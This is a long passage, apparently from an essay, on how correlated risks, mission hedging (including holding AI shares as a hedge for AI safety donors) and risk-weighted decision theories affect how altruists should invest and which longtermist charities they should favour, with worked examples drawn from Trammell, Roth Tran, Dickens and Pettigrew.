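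A single correlation figure can mislead when a bet is tied to many possible worlds. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, use a more exact condition called positive expectation dependence. It holds if learning that the rest of the world has turned out no better than any given level never raises the bet's expected result. If so, the covariance term can't be positive for any concave valuation.

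Buchak's theory has a similar term, which is why the agent with r(p) = p² refused a bet that paid off only in the better half of worlds. To first order, this agent gives the bet's result a weight that falls from 2 in the worst world to 0 in the best, so losses in the worse half count three times as much as gains in the better half. An agent who also had a logarithmic valuation would be more cautious still, and in the two-world example would need a prize of 9 units to risk 1.

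Stochastic dominance can't justify accepting the bet either. The proof in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* assumes that the rest of the world has the same distribution whether the bet wins or loses. If the bet loses in every world below the median, accepting it makes all those worlds slightly worse, so the world is more likely to fall short of levels well below the median. Accepting therefore can't stochastically dominate declining, however uncertain the rest of the world is.

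*Risky Choices and Correlated Background Risk* calls independence "often unrealistic" and shows that ignoring correlation can lead to the wrong decision. It also finds that positive correlation can sometimes be an advantage when the background multiplies a project's payoff instead of adding to it. For instance, a charity's fundraising does more good if it succeeds in the years when each dollar achieves the most.

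### A thousand managers of one fortune

Altruists came to this problem through their investments. In a 2013 essay, Christiano rejected the idea that a small donor should be risk-neutral. His argument starts from the observation that someone who is 50% richer seems to give about 50% more. If markets do 10% better, then, a cause can expect about 10% more money, whether it has one donor or a million.

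Christiano also explains why investors' fortunes move together. If two people have equally good portfolios that are not perfectly correlated, both gain by swapping half of what they own, because the mixture varies less in value. After enough of these trades, everyone's risk resembles the market's.

How much risk a donor should take therefore depends very little on their share of a cause's funding, and mainly on how quickly returns diminish as the whole cause's funding grows. In an online exchange, Christiano agreed that the correlation between donors' bets wouldn't matter if returns didn't diminish at all. The 2013 essay still recommends risky investments, partly because Christiano thought returns diminish slowly for most causes and suspected that other altruists were investing too cautiously.

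The economist Philip Trammell later made the same point with a simpler example, in *Against much financial risk tolerance*. Suppose the best portfolio for a billionaire is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and the billionaire divides $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them choose that mix, the last manager should choose it too, rather than put the remaining $1 million all into shares on the grounds that it is only a thousandth of the fortune. Every other manager could reason the same way, and if they all did, the billionaire would own only shares.

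The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a costly example for altruists. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Earlier that year, 80,000 Hours had published an interview with Bankman-Fried and described his willingness to give up a certain $1 billion for a 10% chance of $15 billion as "totally rational". In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, the interviewer, Wiblin (2022), withdrew that description and leaned towards the certain $1 billion.

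Wiblin would still gamble if the sum were a thousandth as large, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the funding of the relevant causes. But if small donors all take the same risks, they "may all get hammered at once". In the comments, Wiblin regretted not saying in the interview that the case for boldness assumes uncorrelated risks.

One commenter there estimated that the movement had about $60 billion at the time of the interview and about $20 billion after the collapse. If the good the movement does rises with the logarithm of its funding, each remaining dollar became three times as valuable, the same ratio as between the two worlds in the example above.

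### Private risks and shared risks

Trammell accepts the smallness argument for idiosyncratic risk, which affects one venture and is unrelated to other donors' fortunes. Small donors therefore shouldn't always copy everyone else. Suppose a coin toss pays slightly more than it costs on average, and only one donor can bet on it, in any amount. A donor who funds a whole cause should bet only a small part of their wealth, but a donor who provides a tiny share of the funding should bet everything they have set aside for the cause.

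Start-ups are the nearest real equivalent. Founders usually can't sell most of their company, because buyers suspect the founder knows of some problem or will work less hard after selling. They therefore bear a lot of idiosyncratic risk, and the companies they still choose to start should pay them extra for it on average. An altruist who minds this risk less can collect the extra return, which supports Shulman's advice to Sam, the Google engineer.

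But start-ups also rise and fall with the stock market, often more sharply than established companies. Trammell imagines a group of altruists whose best portfolio would be 60% shares and 40% bonds, and assumes that start-ups carry twice as much market risk as shares. If the companies of founders like Sam make up 30% of the group's wealth, they already provide all the market risk the group wants, so the other donors should hold only bonds.

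An investment that is uncorrelated with other altruists' investments can be worthwhile even if its average return is lower. *Uncorrelated investments for altruists* models a small donor to causes with logarithmic returns. Other altruists borrow to invest in a portfolio of shares and bonds that returns 3% a year before borrowing. The donor can switch to an equally volatile asset that returns 1% but is uncorrelated with that portfolio. By the essay's estimate, switching is as good as a guaranteed extra return of 0.7% a year, or $7,000 on $1 million.

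Idiosyncratic risk can also become shared if many altruists depend on the same company. *When to diversify?* splits a donor's expected impact as the formula above does, into the expected financial return times the expected good done per dollar, plus the covariance between them. It warns of a large negative covariance for donors who invest in a risky company that already makes up much of the movement's wealth (30% in its example). For some investments, it estimates that the covariance is worth more than 1% a year, which is large compared with ordinary returns.

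*The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset* estimates that if effective altruists have about $30 billion in overly concentrated investments, diversifying them could be worth up to $1 billion a year in extra donations. It makes a possible exception for shares in a private company that other altruists can't buy.

The AI company Anthropic is the largest current case. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation in early 2026. That is nearly ten times what the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving had donated in its history. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* argues that donors focused on the long-term future are too exposed to the company, because an extra dollar is worth less to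 them if Anthropic does well. But the essay treats this reason to sell as only about a fifth as important as the better returns expected elsewhere.

The covariance can be hard to judge even when the exposure is obvious. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that AI shares would lose most of their value if advanced AI goes badly, which is when donations are needed most. It also mentions the opposite possibility, that a fall in these shares would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected, making donations to reduce its dangers less urgent. Some donors choose investments for their covariance with need, a strategy called mission hedging.

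### How closely do fortunes move together?

Simon_M, commenting on Trammell's essay, objected that it greatly overstates these correlations. Share prices are only loosely correlated with the world economy, less with poor countries' economies, and less still with opportunities for giving. Some of the worst problems in poor countries come from natural disasters, which have little to do with the stock market. So a donor's cause probably depends less on share prices than an ordinary investor's own spending does, and the donor should be willing to take more market risk than the investor.

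Trammell had already accepted part of this in his essay. The incomes of the world's poorest people probably follow the global economy less closely than average, which might justify a riskier portfolio for a fund that helps them. But when share prices rise, other donors and governments may have more to spend on malaria. Wages in Nairobi may also rise and push up the price of food from rural Kenya, so the farmers who sell it eat better and are less likely to die if they catch malaria. Either change would make an extra donation achieve less. Published estimates of the cost of saving a life wouldn't show these changes clearly, because the estimates rely on studies from earlier years.

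Another commenter, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, thought the connection was weak from year to year but stronger over decades. Government budgets in poor countries, foreign aid and subsistence farming don't follow global share prices closely in the short run. Most donors also plan to spend fairly soon. Even a permanent endowment that earns and spends 7% a year will have spent about three-quarters of today's money within 20 years. Trammell agreed that the long-run connection needed more study and might be weak enough to justify bolder investing.

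The critics' argument is stronger for large causes such as malaria, where a bad year for shares is unlikely to remove most of the funding, but Trammell's is stronger for small causes that depend on a few donors in one industry. If such a cause loses two-thirds of its money and returns are logarithmic, each remaining dollar becomes three times as valuable. Even if returns diminish at the slower rate that Open Philanthropy estimated for highly rated charities, each dollar becomes about 1.5 times as valuable, which is enough to make it a mistake to take the bet that gains 1.2 or loses 1.

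Trammell assumes that donors are risk-neutral about the good they do, so the only reason for caution in this debate is the diminishing returns to money. Risk aversion about total value adds a second covariance, between the bet's payoff and the value of the world. This covariance is usually small, because a stock market boom doesn't make the whole world three times as good. If a boom makes the world 5% better, an altruist who values the world logarithmically needs a prize of about 1.05 units to risk 1 unit on the boom.

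An agent with r(p) = p² needs a similar prize, about 1.06 if total value is roughly normally distributed and averages a tenth of a standard deviation more in a boom than in a slump. The required prize is much larger only if the bet depends on something that largely determines how good the world is, such as how much animals suffer or whether a new technology turns out to be dangerous.

### The size of the group

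In the earlier example, total value is a billion units, and each altruist can add 1 unit for certain or take an even chance of adding 2.1. If 200 million altruists all gamble, each on a separate coin flip, together they add 210 million units on average, with a standard deviation of only about 15,000. Someone with a logarithmic valuation would give up about a tenth of a unit to remove the whole group's risk.

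If one coin decides every bet, the group instead faces the largest gamble in that example, an even chance of adding 420 million units or nothing. The cautious choice there was the certain gain. All 200 million altruists would do better by taking the certain unit, even though none of them can change total value by more than about two billionths.

They would do best if about 55 million of them gambled and the other 145 million took the certain unit. Total value would then be 10% higher if the coin wins than if it loses, which is just enough to offset the gamble's higher average payoff. An altruist should therefore take the certain unit on learning that everyone else is gambling on this coin, and gamble on learning that nobody else is. Trammell similarly advises small donors to work out what the group's portfolio should look like, find out what it does look like, and invest to bring the two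 closer together.

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* offers a parallel from evolutionary theory. In its model, if individuals face separate risks, the whole population can safely behave in the way that is best for each individual, but if the same shocks hit everyone, some individuals have to behave differently for the population to survive.

Most real bets are neither independent nor identical. If N altruists make equally risky bets and any two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their combined result is

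N × Var(x) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each altruist's share of the group's risk premium is therefore roughly 1 + (N − 1)ρ times the premium on the same bet made alone. For 200 million altruists, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the premium by about two million, to about 0.001 units each, which is still far below the gamble's advantage of 0.05. At a correlation of about 0.5, the premium cancels roughly the whole advantage.

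An altruist therefore has to consider the size of the group whose results move together, and how closely they move, instead of the size of their own contribution. The group's members don't need to know each other or share any aims. They could be companies that each regard their own part in a common danger as negligible, or donors who all rely on the same mistaken estimate.

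## Mission hedging

Donors who all hold the same shares lose money together, just when each remaining dollar matters most. A donor can instead choose assets that pay most when money does most for the cause, a strategy called mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares so that it has more money if people burn more oil.

Suppose a donor gives to AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A dollar does 1 unit of good if AI advances slowly and 3 units if it advances fast, because the danger is then greater. The donor can put each dollar into a bond that always returns $1.05, or into a fund of AI shares that returns $1.30 in the fast case and $0.70 in the slow case. The fund does

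½ × 3 × 1.3 + ½ × 1 × 0.7 = 2.3

units of good on average, and the bond does 2.1. The donor should buy the fund, even though it is riskier than the bond and earns less on average.

This calculation includes no risk aversion. Even an arbitrarily small donor who counts every unit of good equally shouldn't maximize expected money. According to the smallness argument, small altruists should maximize the expected good they do, which is the same as maximizing expected money only if the good a dollar does is unrelated to how the investment turns out.

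The fund is better as long as a dollar does more than 1.4 times as much good in the fast case, but other donors can push the ratio below that. If they all hold the fund, the cause has nearly twice as much money in the fast case as in the slow one, and the best projects may already have funding. If this lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.2, the bond wins:

| | Money if AI is fast | Money if AI is slow | Average money | Average good at a ratio of 3 | Average good at a ratio of 1.2 |
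|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fund | $1.30 | $0.70 | $1.00 | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| Bond | $1.05 | $1.05 | $1.05 | 2.10 | 1.155 |

This happens only if returns to the cause diminish quite quickly. If returns are logarithmic, the ratio falls only to about 1.6, and the last donor should still buy the fund. For the ratio to fall to 1.2, relative risk aversion must be about 1.5. The donors as a group would then do best with about 84% of their money in the fund, so one small donor should buy the fund if the others have less than that share in it, and the bond if they have more.

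### Other reasons to buy or avoid the same shares

An ordinary hedge makes the investor's own finances more predictable. If a bakery has a 10% profit margin and its only cost is wheat, a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out nearly half its profit, and wheat futures can protect it almost perfectly. A mission hedge makes the donor's wealth less predictable so that it rises and falls with the need for money. It is also usually weaker than the bakery's hedge, because a dollar becomes only slightly more useful when a problem gets 5% worse, and no share price tracks the problem exactly.

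Mission hedging also differs from buying AI shares in the belief that the market underestimates AI. Buying for that reason is ordinary return-seeking, and it requires the donor to know better than other investors. A mission hedge can be worthwhile even if the shares are fairly priced.

Sometimes money does more good when things are going well. Jonathan Harris, founder of the Total Portfolio Project, therefore prefers the broader term mission-correlated investing, as *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* explains. In one example from *Mission correlated investing*, the success of meat substitutes in Western countries shows that the business works, so promoting them elsewhere becomes more effective. An animal charity that expects this should buy shares in meat-substitute companies rather than meat companies. Harris calls this mission leveraging, because it makes the good outcome better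 and the bad outcome worse. A risk-neutral altruist should be just as willing to leverage as to hedge, since both increase the expected amount of good.

### Foundations that invest in what they oppose

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced mission hedging as a third option in a debate about how foundations should invest their endowments. Some foundations sell their shares in companies they object to. Others keep a "firewall" between their investments and their charitable work, and seek the best financial return for the risk. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Roth Tran argues that both groups ignore the connection between a company's profits and the foundation's need for money.

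In the basic model, a foundation exists to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. It first divides its endowment among assets. An unpredictable shock then changes both the returns on those assets and the amount of smoking, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing smoking. The investments themselves don't affect how much people smoke.

The foundation gains from hedging if an extra dollar is worth more when there is more smoking. This could be because each further unit of harm is worse than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. It could also be because a given sum removes a fixed fraction of the harm. A campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and, for the same money, 200,000 in a country with 20 million. The second reason holds even if every unit of harm is equally bad, so it applies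 to a small, risk-neutral altruist too.

Let M be the value of one more dollar to the foundation. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j then changes expected utility in proportion to

E[M] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) × Cov(M, market return above the safe rate) + Cov(M, εⱼ − εₖ)

The first term is the difference in expected returns. In the second, β measures how strongly an asset moves with the whole stock market. A foundation that trains unemployed people needs more money in a recession, so it should prefer a low β. One that protects open land from developers might prefer a high β, because developers build more when markets boom. In the third term, ε is the part of an asset's return that is specific to the company. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of this risk. But if tobacco companies do unexpectedly well when more people smoke, a foundation that fights lung cancer should take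 on more of it.

Other things being equal, then, the foundation should own more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor. Roth Tran concludes that firewall foundations own too few of them and that divesting foundations own even fewer.

Roth Tran adds three possible drawbacks to the model. Donors may give less to a foundation that owns tobacco shares, the investment may help the tobacco company, and the foundation's managers may hate owning the shares. The first often doesn't apply, since 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011. Roth Tran doesn't oppose divestment in general, and told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims, for example, has no single problem to hedge against.

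### How much should a donor hedge?

*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt 2018) extends the idea to careers, political donations and government budgets. For instance, someone worried about dangerous AI might work at a leading AI company so that they could blow the whistle if the company were about to build something harmful.

Hillebrandt's main numerical example is a $1 million endowment for fighting climate change. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 whatever happens. Oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, with equal probability. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. On average, the oil shares earn $15,000 less but buy 3,050 years of healthy life, compared with 2,750 for the diversified portfolio. The oil shares do more good only if money is more than four times as effective in the severe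 case, which is a demanding condition.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, calculates the best size for a hedge in *A preliminary model of mission correlated investing*. The model assumes that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to the size of the problem, and that investment returns and the problem both follow lognormal distributions. The hedge is an asset that has no correlation with the rest of the portfolio and earns nothing on average, such as oil shares combined with a bet against the stock market. The share of wealth to put into it is

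(correlation with the problem × volatility of the problem) ÷ (relative risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

With a correlation of 0.25, volatilities of 20% for the problem and 18% for the hedge, and a relative risk aversion of 1.5, this is

(0.25 × 0.20) ÷ (1.5 × 0.18) ≈ 0.185

The donor should put 18.5% of their wealth into the hedge and 165% into a diversified global portfolio, borrowing to pay for the excess. The hedge is then about a tenth of everything the donor owns. That share ranges from 1.7% to 29% across the inputs that Dickens considers reasonable. Overall, Dickens thinks hedging should account for 5–20% of a portfolio's risk.

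Hedging raises expected utility by only 0.01% to 0.3%, and most donors would gain more by first diversifying the investments they already have. The result also depends on how the value of a dollar changes. An expert told Dickens that the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air scales roughly with the square root of its concentration, which would halve the size of the best hedge for climate change.

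Under the formula, the hedge gets larger as a donor's risk aversion falls, and it grows without limit as risk aversion approaches zero. But Dickens intends the formula to apply to all of a cause's donors combined, so a small donor still has to account for what the others hold.

### Hedging against fast AI progress

The case for holding AI shares is that faster progress would probably raise their price and leave less time for safety research. Dickens compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the crucial one. Each extra draw matters more when time is short, because with plenty of time someone else would probably draw the same idea later.

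In a comment on Hillebrandt's essay, Jonas Vollmer estimated how much such a hedge might be worth. He assumed that AI shares return 20% a year for ten years if advanced AI arrives soon, that money is then ten times as useful, and that utility is logarithmic. Under these assumptions, holding AI shares was as good as earning an extra 2% a year. Dickens replied that a concentrated portfolio loses more to volatility, and with that correction the benefit became a loss of 1.1% a year. But if money is 100 times as useful when AI arrives soon, the corrected model makes the hedge worth an extra 24% a year. The hedge's value therefore depends mostly on how much more useful money would be if AI arrives soon, which nobody knows well.

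*When to diversify?* estimates the benefit of AI shares to a safety donor at about 1% a year (range 0.4% to 3%) and suggests that such a donor might hold 20% of their portfolio in them.

Dickens's later essay, *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), is more sceptical. It asks whether a donor's next dollar should go into AI shares or into a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. If the alternative is the global market portfolio, the answer depends on how much the speed of AI progress varies and how closely AI shares follow it:

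| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed for AI shares to win |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | no plausible correlation is enough |

Dickens's estimates of the volatility ranged from about 4% to 20%, and the correlation was probably around 0.2 or 0.3 for a simple basket of shares. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the 0.15 for large American companies in general. Dickens thought it 70% likely that safety donors should not add such a hedge.

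This result depends heavily on borrowing. Dickens assumes that the global portfolio returns 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, and that AI shares return 7% with a volatility of 25%. A donor who borrows at 2% to reach a volatility of 30% can then expect about 12% a year from the global portfolio but only about 8% from AI shares. Reaching that volatility with the global portfolio requires borrowing more than twice one's own wealth, which few foundations would do. Dickens accepts that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge.

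The evidence on correlations is also old, ending in 2021, when AI was a small part of the business of companies such as Google. Donors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which specializes in AI and had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Its shares may follow AI progress more closely than a semiconductor index did, but they also move for other reasons. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares fell 1.4% on 23 November 2026, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by about 6%.

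### Why the hedge might fail

The most obvious objection is that buying AI shares finances the danger. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors must account for at least 20% of all investment in polluting companies before their choices lead any of those companies to clean up. *When to diversify?* estimates that a dollar invested in an average listed American company enlarges it by about three cents, and a very large company by less. In this section's opening example, the AI fund did 0.2 units more good per dollar than the bond. Three cents of growth would cancel that advantage only if each dollar of growth did more than three times as much harm as a donated dollar does good on average.

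This reply works for existing shares, which one investor buys from another, but much less well for new ones. Hillebrandt warns that a hedge can do harm if it provides money that a company couldn't have raised elsewhere, as early funding for a start-up might. A donor can avoid some of the problem by buying shares in a less objectionable company whose value also depends on AI, though the hedge will usually be weaker.

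Conflicts of interest seem harder to avoid. Roth Tran notes that if an endowment pays its staff's salaries and depends on a company's profits, the staff may put less effort into opposing that company. An AI safety foundation with AI shares would lose money whenever it won support for a rule that slowed the industry. The hedge also works less well if the foundation's spending hurts the company. For example, if investors expect a successful anti-smoking campaign to follow any rise in smoking, they will pay less for tobacco shares when smoking rises. Technical safety research might not reduce AI companies' profits, but a campaign for strict regulation could.

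The money might also arrive too late. Hillebrandt suggests that the value of a dollar could rise as a problem gets worse and then fall once it is too late to do anything. Dickens thinks a hedge against AI works only if progress speeds up well before AI transforms the world, so that donors have time to sell their shares and pay for research. In the original example, the bond is better if fast progress has more than about a 53% chance of leaving no time to use the money. Very fast progress could even make money less useful than slow progress would, if it left little hope of finishing enough research. A donor who expects this should hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor.

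Finally, no asset can usefully pay out after a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys the financial system. AI shares can hedge against fast progress, but not against the catastrophe it might lead to. A bank could sell a contract that pays when AI progress speeds up, but Dickens expects the contract to cost too much to be worth buying.

### What safety donors already own

An AI safety donor deciding whether to buy AI shares needs to know how much of the cause's future funding already depends on them. There is no complete account of AI safety donors' investments, but gifts linked to Anthropic could soon far exceed the cause's other funding.

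In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic repeated its co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity. The founders together held about 1.69 billion shares. Sataua valued the pledges at $79.4 billion, using the price from the latest private funding round. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November, the pledges were worth $112 billion, about three times the estimate from early 2026.

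Canelakes describes other gifts that depend on the same share price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company matches their pledges. Together these were worth about $156 billion on 19 November, when the shares traded at around $95, and about $144 billion four days later, when they traded at $87.64.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. The filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify their timing or recipients. The Public Benefit Fund may support other kinds of charity or give money directly to groups of people. But even a small fraction would matter, since a tenth of the founders' $112 billion is nearly three times what Coefficient Giving had donated to all causes by early 2026.

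The pledges already work as a mission hedge, because they are worth more if AI companies succeed. But they have the same timing problem as mission hedging. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Recipients would also depend on the company's success without having much say in how it is run. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can give away up to 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes.

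A small safety donor who expects much of this money to reach the cause should therefore hold fewer AI shares than the models imply for the cause as a whole, and perhaps none. The bond could do more good, since it would still be worth $1.05 if AI shares collapsed and the pledges shrank. A donor who expects the money to go elsewhere or arrive too late has a better reason to buy AI shares, if they can sell them in time to use the proceeds.

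## A tiny chance of an enormous difference

A gift to AI safety will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, whichever assets pay for it. The case for giving is the tiny chance that it will make an enormous difference. The same is true of the $1,000 Evie considered giving to prevent human extinction.

The smallness argument's second premise requires an effect to be small relative to total value in every outcome, however improbable. Evie's gift doesn't meet this requirement, because it prevents human extinction in the one case where it makes a difference. Her effect is small only in that this case is very unlikely. So the premise fails even for people who give modest sums.

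Adding a little to total value in every world keeps the altruist on a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight. Moving a small probability δ from a world worth a to a world worth b is different. It raises expected utility by exactly

δ × [u(b) − u(a)]

Here a and b can be far apart on the curve, and making δ smaller doesn't bring them any closer together.

Economists who study insurance similarly distinguish measures that make a disaster less severe from measures that make it less likely. Machina points out that any change to a gamble can be written either as new payoffs with fixed probabilities or as new probabilities with fixed payoffs. But the premise still fails if we write a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction as a change in payoffs, because there is then a one-in-a-million chance that total value changes by the full difference between extinction and survival.

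### What a sliver of probability is worth

Suppose total value will be 0 if humanity goes extinct, 100 if it has a middling future and 200 if it flourishes. Under the square-root valuation, these worlds score 0, 10 and 14.14.

| Where the probability moves | Value per unit of probability, risk-neutral | Value per unit of probability, square root |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 100 | 100 | 10 |
| From 100 to 200 | 100 | 4.14 |

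A risk-neutral altruist gives both moves equal weight, while the cautious altruist gives the move out of extinction 2.4 times as much weight as the other, whether the probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

This can change which charity to support. Suppose one charity would move a one-in-a-million chance from extinction to the middling future, and another would move a two-in-a-million chance from the middling future to flourishing. Risk neutrality favours the second charity by 200 to 100, in millionths of a unit. The square-root valuation favours the first by 10 to 8.28. If the donor gave a thousandth as much, all four numbers would shrink by the same factor, so neither ranking would change.

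Part of the smallness argument survives. Expected utility is linear in probability, so the cautious donor has no reason to be risk-averse about whether their own project will work. Suppose one research programme is sure to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, and another has an even chance of cutting it by 2.1 in a million or doing nothing. The donor should choose the second, because it cuts the overall risk by 1.05 in a million. Small altruists can still be cautious about which futures their work makes more likely.

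This assumes that humanity's future makes up a large share of total value, so that the three worlds are far apart on the curve. Stochastic dominance doesn't restore risk neutrality either, since Tarsney found that a bet with a small enough chance of success needn't dominate a safer option.

### Machina's local utility function

Altruists who reject expected utility theory face the same problem. The theory depends on the independence axiom, which requires that mixing each of two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two we prefer. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina 1982) showed that the theory's main tools work without this axiom, as long as preferences vary smoothly with probabilities.

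Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains the idea using a first-order approximation. Let F₀ be the current probabilities of the various outcomes, F the probabilities after a small shift, and V the agent's valuation of the whole gamble. Then

V(F) − V(F₀) ≈ the sum, over all outcomes x, of U(x; F₀) × (the change in the probability of x)

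The function U(x; F₀) is the local utility function. The agent ranks small shifts in probability the way an expected utility maximizer with that utility function would.

The agent can be risk-averse even over small shifts, because the approximation is linear in the probabilities but U need not be linear in total value. Machina shows that if an agent dislikes every change that spreads out the outcomes without changing their average, then U is concave at every F₀, so this agent is cautious over even the smallest shifts. But the weights depend on the current probabilities, and Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions* that they can change when the risk changes a lot. An actor who can move a large amount of probability therefore can't rely on a single set of weights.

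For Buchak's theory, the weights depend on where an outcome ranks. Chew, Epstein and Zilcha (1986), in *A Correspondence Theorem Between Expected Utility and Smooth Utility*, give the local utility function for valuations of this kind. In Buchak's notation, moving a small probability δ from a world worth a up to a world worth b adds about

δ × ∫ r′(P(t)) du(t), taken over the levels t between a and b

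With r(p) = p², the slope r′(p) is 2p. Suppose extinction (value 0) has a 20% chance, the middling future (100) 60% and flourishing (200) 20%, and that utility equals total value. The chance of reaching at least 100 is 0.8, so the step from 0 to 100 has a weight of 1.6. The chance of reaching 200 is 0.2, so the step from 100 to 200 has a weight of 0.4. A tiny shift in probability from extinction to the middling future therefore counts four times as much as an equal shift from the middling future to flourishing.

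These weights average 1 over all the levels, which is why background uncertainty made Buchak's agents nearly risk-neutral about small bets. But a change in the chance of extinction affects only the levels between extinction and survival, so its weight can stay well above or below 1.

### Should a cautious altruist hasten extinction?

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve it. In Pettigrew's model, a donor can leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. The chances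 of all other futures rise or fall in proportion.

Pettigrew measures value as total human happiness minus suffering, in years of extremely happy life. The last two columns below show what each future contributes to the value of giving to the Happy Future Fund, first for a risk-neutral donor and then for one with r(p) = p¹·⁵.

| Future | Value | Chance now | Contribution, risk-neutral | Contribution, risk-weighted |
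|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (10 billion people for a billion years) | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

A risk-neutral donor should support the Happy Future Fund rather than save a hundred young children, which would add only about 7,000 years of life. But the cautious donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation to doing nothing, and doing nothing to the Happy Future Fund.

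The Happy Future Fund adds 100 times as much probability to the long happy future as to the long miserable one. But the long happy future is the best outcome and very unlikely, so the cautious donor gives each unit of its probability only 1/316 as much weight as a unit of the long miserable future's probability.

This donor isn't especially cautious about ordinary gambles. They value an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody as much as saving about 35 people for certain, whereas an agent with r(p) = p² values it as much as saving 25. A smaller gift wouldn't change the ranking. If the gift had a millionth of the effect, every contribution in the table would be a millionth of the size. Pettigrew also finds that the ranking doesn't depend on the current chance of extinction, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at one in six.

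Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this result as a reason to reject the longtermists' assumptions about value or ethics, but takes no position on what to conclude.

The ranking is much more sensitive to the chances of the extreme futures. If the long miserable future had a one-in-a-billion chance, the Happy Future Fund would come first even for a donor with r(p) = p². For the original cautious donor, it would also come first if both extreme futures were 10,000 times as likely, at 10% and 0.1%. The long happy future would still be 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but its probability would get about a third of the miserable future's weight instead of 1/316.

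The shape of the risk function near zero also matters, and we can learn little about it from choices between ordinary gambles. The function r(p) = 0.414p + 0.586p² gives the same value to an even chance of saving 100 people, but it never discounts an unlikely outcome by more than about 59%. A donor with this function should give to the Happy Future Fund, which adds about 400 million units. Someone can therefore be moderately cautious about everyday risks without having to accept Pettigrew's result.

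Changing what counts as valuable could also reverse the ranking. Art and knowledge might make the long happy future better without their absence making the miserable one worse. To reverse the ranking on the table's figures, they would have to make the happy future nearly three times as good (Pettigrew's estimate is 2.5). Including animals or artificial minds doesn't help, because they could suffer in the miserable future too.

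### Why caution can point either way

Caution made preventing extinction more attractive in the example with worlds worth 0, 100 and 200 because extinction was the worst outcome. In Pettigrew's model, some outcomes were worse than extinction, so caution made preventing it less attractive.

A concave valuation can have either effect too. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival leads to a future worth either 100 or −100. An altruist who counts each unit below zero three times as much as each unit above it will want to prevent extinction only if the good future is more than three times as likely as the bad one. If it is only twice as likely, this altruist will prefer extinction, while a risk-neutral altruist will still want to prevent it.

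We can't learn from either theory how likely the terrible futures are, or whether they would be as bad as the best futures are good. Cautious altruists who disagree about these questions can reach opposite conclusions about extinction, but they can agree that making the worst futures less likely is especially valuable. In another version of Pettigrew's model, both charities also spend some of their money on improving whatever future humanity has. The donor with r(p) = p¹·⁵ switches to the Happy Future Fund when only a small share of the money goes to such improvements, but one with r(p) = p² would switch only if the share were much larger.

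### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far, the donor has used their own attitude to risk. Pettigrew argues that when a choice might harm other people, we should take account of their attitudes instead. This could lead even a risk-neutral donor to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

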